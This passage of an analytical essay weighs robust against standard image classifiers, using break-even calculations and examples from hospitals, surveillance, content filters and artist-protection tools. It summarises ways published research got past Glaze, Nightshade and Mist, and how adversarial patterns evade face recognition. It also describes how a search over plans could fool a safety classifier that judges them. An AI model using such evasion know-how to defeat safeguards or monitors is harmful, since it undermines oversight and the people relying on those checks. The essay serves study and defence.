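The two are equal when q is 0.10/0.65, or about 15%. The standard model makes fewer mistakes overall below that share, and the robust model makes fewer above it.

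A mistake that an attacker causes may do more harm than an ordinary one, because the attacker picks it. If it does k times as much harm, the break-even share becomes

$$q^{*}=\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.55\,k}.$$

Robust training also protects only against changes within its budget. The last column of the table covers the case where half of the attacks exceed that budget and always fool both models.

| Harm of an attacked error, relative to an ordinary one | Break-even share of attacked inputs | Same, if half the attacks exceed the budget |
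|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15.4% | 26.7% |
| 10 times | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 100 times | 0.18% | 0.36% |

The thresholds are different for real models. The best ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 score 99.5%, while the leading robust network scores 93.7% on clean pictures and 73.7% under attack. If the ordinary classifier fails on every attacked picture, and errors on attacked and clean pictures are equally harmful, the two break even when about 7% of pictures are attacked.

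The calculation assumes q is fixed, like the share of patients with a disease. But attackers decide whether to attack, and the choice of model affects their decision. Suppose 12% of inputs come from people who will attack if it is profitable, and an attempt costs them 60% of what a success is worth. They always succeed against the standard model, so they attack it, and its overall error rate is 16.4%. If they attacked the robust model just as often, its error rate would be higher, at 18.6%. But only 45% of attacks on the robust model would succeed, too few to cover their costs. If they give up and send unaltered inputs, its error rate is 15%, so the robust model is the better choice.

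The robust model gives less protection when attackers can easily try again. If each attempt has an independent 45% chance of working, 83% of attackers get past the model within three attempts.

A low attack rate in the past is also poor evidence that attacks will stay rare. KataGo's weakness apparently went unexploited until researchers trained an adversary to find it. An insurer that starts paying claims based on a model's output gives people a new reason to attack the model.

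### Errors that someone can choose

The security argument for removing vulnerable features is that attackers can cause errors deliberately, so a model with a low average error rate can still be unsafe. For example, a face-recognition gate that wrongly admits one stranger in 1,000 will probably turn away any given burglar, unless he can wear a pattern that makes the gate admit him every time.

Blocking known attacks one at a time has a poor record. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that defences against adversarial examples have repeatedly failed against attacks designed with them in mind. Whoever moves second has the advantage, and with a classifier that is usually the attacker. Removing the features that attacks exploit should stay effective for longer, because it doesn't depend on recognising a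 particular attack.

One reply is that an attacker who can't use faint patterns will use something else, such as another patient's scan or an edited side marker. Robust training is therefore most worthwhile where small alterations are the easiest way to cheat, for example because a person also looks at the input and would notice a bigger one.

### Overseeing a model by its reasons

Some would remove non-robust features even from a model that nobody attacks, so that people can check its reasoning. Ilyas and colleagues argue that people cannot expect explanations of a model that relies on such features to be both meaningful to them and faithful to the model. They add that methods that push a model's explanations to look sensible hide features the model uses. In their view, developers who want interpretable models have to build human preferences into training.

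The invented cat-and-dog classifier from the first section shows the difficulty. For 14% of the animals, a faint fur texture conflicts with the ear shape, and the classifier's prediction follows the texture. People can understand an explanation based only on the ears, but for those animals the prediction goes against the ear shape. Adding the texture would make the explanation accurate, but people couldn't check it by looking at the picture.

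This is a good reason to distrust tidy explanations of ordinary networks, but a weaker reason to think that robust training would make it clear why a network gives its answers, because that assumes people understand robust features. Reznik and colleagues found images on which robust networks and people rely on different features. People can also oversee a model without knowing its reasons by comparing its answers with actual outcomes, as when a hospital checks predictions against biopsies. This works less well when the outcome is learned late or never. A lender that rejects an applicant, for example, never learns whether they would have repaid.

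Writers on AI safety worry more broadly that a network can learn a concept that matches the intended one on natural inputs but differs from it elsewhere, and they take adversarial examples as a sign of this. A slightly wrong concept of "cat" does little harm while the network sorts photographs, but such an error becomes dangerous if another system searches for whatever the network rates most highly. Suppose a network judges whether plans are safe and wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. It is reliable enough for a person who submits a handful of plans, but a planning system that tries a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass.

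Some of these writers expect such gaps to survive any practical amount of training, while others think adversarial training would close them if the network and its training set were large enough. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues give some support to the second view, because changes designed with robust networks often altered what people saw as well.

Adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes and a correct answer for each. For photographs, the allowed changes can be limited to small ones that leave the original label correct. A search through possible plans has no such limit, and nobody could label every plan it might reach. The safety concern is therefore a strong reason to want networks with better concepts, but only an indirect reason to remove features that depend on faint pixel patterns.

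### What people lose when nobody attacks

In the example, the robust model misclassifies 1,500 of 10,000 unaltered scans, and the standard model misclassifies 500. If nobody ever tampers with the scans, using the robust model gives 1,000 more patients a wrong result without protecting anyone from an attack. This harm is easy to overlook because no attacker causes it and no single case stands out.

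Those who favour removal can argue that part of the standard model's 95% accuracy may depend on recognising one hospital's scanner. If so, its lead may shrink or disappear at the next hospital. A fair comparison would measure both models' accuracy where doctors will use them. Larger training sets have also narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, so it is not fixed.

One argument for keeping the vulnerable features is that a network can only discover patterns that its training lets it use. Ilyas and colleagues remark that, to a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. A researcher who demands robustness from the start rules out some of these patterns before investigating them.

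That seems right for exploratory work, though the retina and X-ray studies don't show how much a robust network would have missed. But it is a poor reason to leave deployed models vulnerable, because adversarial training leaves the data unchanged. As long as an archive keeps its original images, someone can later train an unconstrained network on them.

### Vulnerability as protection from surveillance

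In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) question whether a model's vulnerability is always a defect. Their main example is face recognition. The police, employers and landlords who use it usually have more power than the people they use it on, who may be unable to opt out. Security researchers call anyone who fools the system an attacker, but the system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber.

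Some attacks on machine-learning systems have worthy aims. A photographer can alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software is less likely to detect the faces. Other attacks can reveal whether a company has a particular person's picture in its face-recognition data, which might help that person sue. When a lender keeps its model secret, extracting the model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race. Securing these systems against attacks prevents these uses as well as criminal ones.

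Albert and colleagues also fear an arms race. In their scenario, protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing and then glasses with adversarial patterns. Eventually the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or their walk.

They want vendors to turn away clients with poor human-rights records, refuse to harden systems that governments use against protesters, and build in features that log misuse or disable the tool. They don't ask researchers to give up work on robustness. They admit that voluntary measures can do little against organised abuse, as attempts to restrain the spyware industry have shown.

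The paper makes a good case that calling a system "secure" is incomplete without saying for whom. Its case for leaving vulnerabilities in place is weaker, because a weakness that helps protesters avoid identification also helps bank robbers. The arms race in the scenario also starts with evasion, so a system that is easy to evade may push a government towards more intrusive methods.

The protection may also be short-lived. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey alter the photographs people post, so that face-recognition models trained on them fail to recognise those people in later, unaltered pictures. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, explain that this gives a false sense of security because people alter a photograph once, before posting it, and it then has to fool every future model. A company that has collected the photograph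 can wait for better computer vision and train a new model on it, even if it doesn't know about the tool. A pattern worn in front of a camera has a similar problem if the operator keeps the footage.

### How well Glaze and Nightshade have held up

Artists use the same kind of weakness against image generators. Anyone can fine-tune a generator, or train it a little further, on a few pictures by one artist so that it imitates their style. *Glaze* (2023) introduced a free tool that tries to prevent this. The tool changes a picture so that it looks almost the same to people, but the generator's encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, represents it as if it had a different style. A generator fine-tuned on protected charcoal portraits might produce something closer to abstract painting.

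Nightshade, from the same University of Chicago laboratory, targets companies that collect pictures in bulk. Its altered pictures teach an image generator the wrong associations for particular words. Both tools corrupt a model's training rather than fool a trained classifier, so their outputs aren't strictly adversarial examples, but they also depend on changes that affect models far more than people. Paradowski (2025), in *Light in the darkness*, reports more than 8.8 million downloads of the two tools.

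Here the artist has to act first, which gives the copier the advantage. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on pictures by ten artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned one generator on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, then paid online workers to judge which output looked better and which was closer to the artist's style. Workers would prefer the output based on protected art 50% of the time if a tool gave no protection, and close to 0% of the time if it worked perfectly.

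The most effective way around the tools was to add random noise to the protected pictures and then enlarge them with an existing upscaling program. The figure for the median artist was then above 40% with every tool. With Glaze, the figure was 30% even when the researchers made no attempt to get around it, although its makers' tests had implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attributed the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which an artist can't control. Protection also varied a lot between artists, and the tools give artists no way to check how well their own work is protected.

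Glaze's makers responded with version 2.1, designed to resist this attack. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) describe a different attack in *LightShed*. They used the protection tools to generate many examples, then trained a network to recognise and remove the changes. The network detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade without flagging any clean ones, and they report that it also works against Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) takes this success as a sign that existing tools use only a small, regular subset of the changes they could make.

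*Nightshade* (2023) argues that detection would still give artists what they want, because a company that filters out the altered pictures no longer trains on them. But LightShed can remove the alterations as well as detect them, so a company could train on the cleaned pictures anyway.

By 2026, people who wanted to copy protected pictures no longer needed special software to remove the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to general-purpose image models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". They report that this defeated six kinds of protection and outperformed the specialised attacks they compared it with. The image model still removed the protection when they included the model in the process that creates it, so that the protection could adapt. Their user study covered Mist, so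 it doesn't directly test the current version of Glaze.

The makers of Glaze say on its website that it is "not a permanent solution" and hope it will help artists until the law protects them better. Tools like Glaze may still deter casual copiers, but the evidence suggests that determined ones can get past them. Artists can protect new work with a newer version, but they can't recall copies that other people have already saved.

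This weakens the political case for leaving models vulnerable. Someone who wants to copy pictures doesn't have to wait for researchers to build a robust generator, because removing the adversarial perturbations from the pictures first has much the same effect.

### One model to explore, another to decide

Scientists can train an unconstrained network to find out whether a pattern exists, and use a robust one where a decision depends on the answer. If somebody can describe the pattern, researchers can pass it on to the robust model. Once Delavari and colleagues had reported longer blood vessels in men's eyes, for example, other researchers could measure vessel length and give the measurement to a robust model. A pattern that nobody can describe is harder to pass on, because a robust model that receives the unconstrained network's answer also inherits its vulnerability.

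An organisation can also run both models on every input and ask a person to settle disagreements. Suppose the robust model in the earlier illustration repeats all the standard model's mistakes on unaltered inputs and makes some of its own. The models then disagree on 10% of unaltered inputs. They also disagree on at least 55% of attacked inputs, where the robust model is right and the standard one is wrong. If the person always settles disagreements correctly, the combination gets 95% of unaltered inputs and at least 55% of attacked inputs right, matching the better model in each case.

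This arrangement requires somebody to look at about one input in ten. If attackers alter 1% of inputs, and the models disagree on 55% of those, only about 5% of what the reviewer sees will be attacks. The reviewer must also be able to tell the right answer. The arrangement would suit classifying pictures of cats and dogs, but not predicting sex from images of the retina, unless the reviewer can look up the patient's record.

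### Blending two classifiers

Another approach averages the probabilities that the two models give to each class:

$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{standard}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}.$$

At worst, an attacker can make the standard model put all its probability on one wrong class. Let m be the probability the robust model gives to the correct class on the attacked input, minus the highest probability it gives to any wrong class. A mix that gives the robust model weight α is sure to be right if αm > 1 − α, which means α > 1/(1 + m). Since m can't be more than 1, the robust model always needs more than half of the weight for this guarantee.

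Here are three invented inputs with α = 0.7. Each cell gives the probability of the correct class, then the probability of the most likely wrong class.

| Input | Robust model | Standard model | Mix | Mix is right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, robust model narrowly wrong | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.32 | Yes |
| Attacked, robust model confident | 0.75, 0.15 | 0, 1 | 0.53, 0.41 | Yes |
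| Attacked, robust model hesitant | 0.50, 0.30 | 0, 1 | 0.35, 0.51 | No |

The standard model corrects some of the robust model's low-confidence mistakes on unaltered inputs, but it also overturns some of the robust model's low-confidence correct predictions under attack. Blending therefore works well when the robust model is more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones. Raising α makes the mix more robust but usually less accurate on unaltered inputs. Researchers have to attack the mix as a whole to measure its robustness properly, since a real attacker would do the same.

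### Controlling who can alter the inputs

Access controls reduce the share of attacked inputs without changing the model. A hospital can accept only files that its own scanners have digitally signed, and a website can limit how many times an account may resubmit a rejected picture. In the example where attackers can retry without penalty, allowing one attempt instead of three lowers an attacker's chance of success against the robust model from 83% to 45%. The limit doesn't protect the standard model, because the attack works on the first attempt.

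Access controls and digital signatures don't help if the person with a motive to cheat already has access. A clinic that wants to defraud an insurer, for example, can alter an image before signing it because the clinic owns the scanner. A signature also can't protect against a pattern that someone wears in front of the camera.

### A telescope, a scanner and a content filter

The three settings below differ in who can alter an input and in how soon anyone would find out.

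| | Telescope survey | Hospital scanner | Content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could alter an input | Hardly anyone outside the project | Staff, or a clinic that profits from a diagnosis | Anyone who uploads a picture |
| How a mistake comes to light | Further observations | Biopsies or the patient's later health | Someone looks at the picture |
| Main worry | Artefacts of the instrument | Shortcuts, and sometimes fraud | Deliberate evasion |
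| Reasonable starting point | Unconstrained model, checked on another telescope | Most accurate model at new hospitals, with controls on files | Robust model for risky uploads, with human review |

Practically none of the telescope's inputs are attacked, so robust training would lower the network's accuracy for little or no gain in security. It might still be worth trying if it helped the network adapt to a new instrument, but astronomers can test that directly.

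In the hospital case, the better model depends on who relies on the answer. If people tamper with one scan in 1,000, the illustrative robust model is better only if an error on an altered scan does at least 180 times as much harm as an error on an unaltered one. Such a ratio is unlikely when a hospital reads scans from its own machines for its own patients. If 5% of the scans an insurer receives are altered, a ratio of about 3.5 is enough. It could therefore be sensible for the hospital to use the standard model and the insurer to use the robust one.

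Robustness has a drawback even in content filters, which seem the clearest case for it because people try to evade them every day. Most people who upload pictures aren't trying to evade the filter, but a robust model's lower accuracy affects them too. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 uploads break the rules, that their owners have altered half of those 100, and that each model is equally accurate on permitted pictures and unaltered forbidden ones. The standard model misses about 53 forbidden pictures and wrongly blocks 495 permitted ones, while the robust model misses 30 and wrongly blocks 1,485. The robust model therefore wrongly blocks 44 more permitted pictures for each extra forbidden one it catches.

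That may be acceptable if the forbidden pictures show child abuse, but probably not if they are advertisements. The platform can improve the ratio by using the robust model only where evasion is common. If 20% of a group's uploads break the rules and half of those are altered, as before, the robust model wrongly blocks fewer than two extra pictures for each extra one it catches. Some evaders would then move to accounts with a clean history, so the platform would have to keep checking where the attacks come from.
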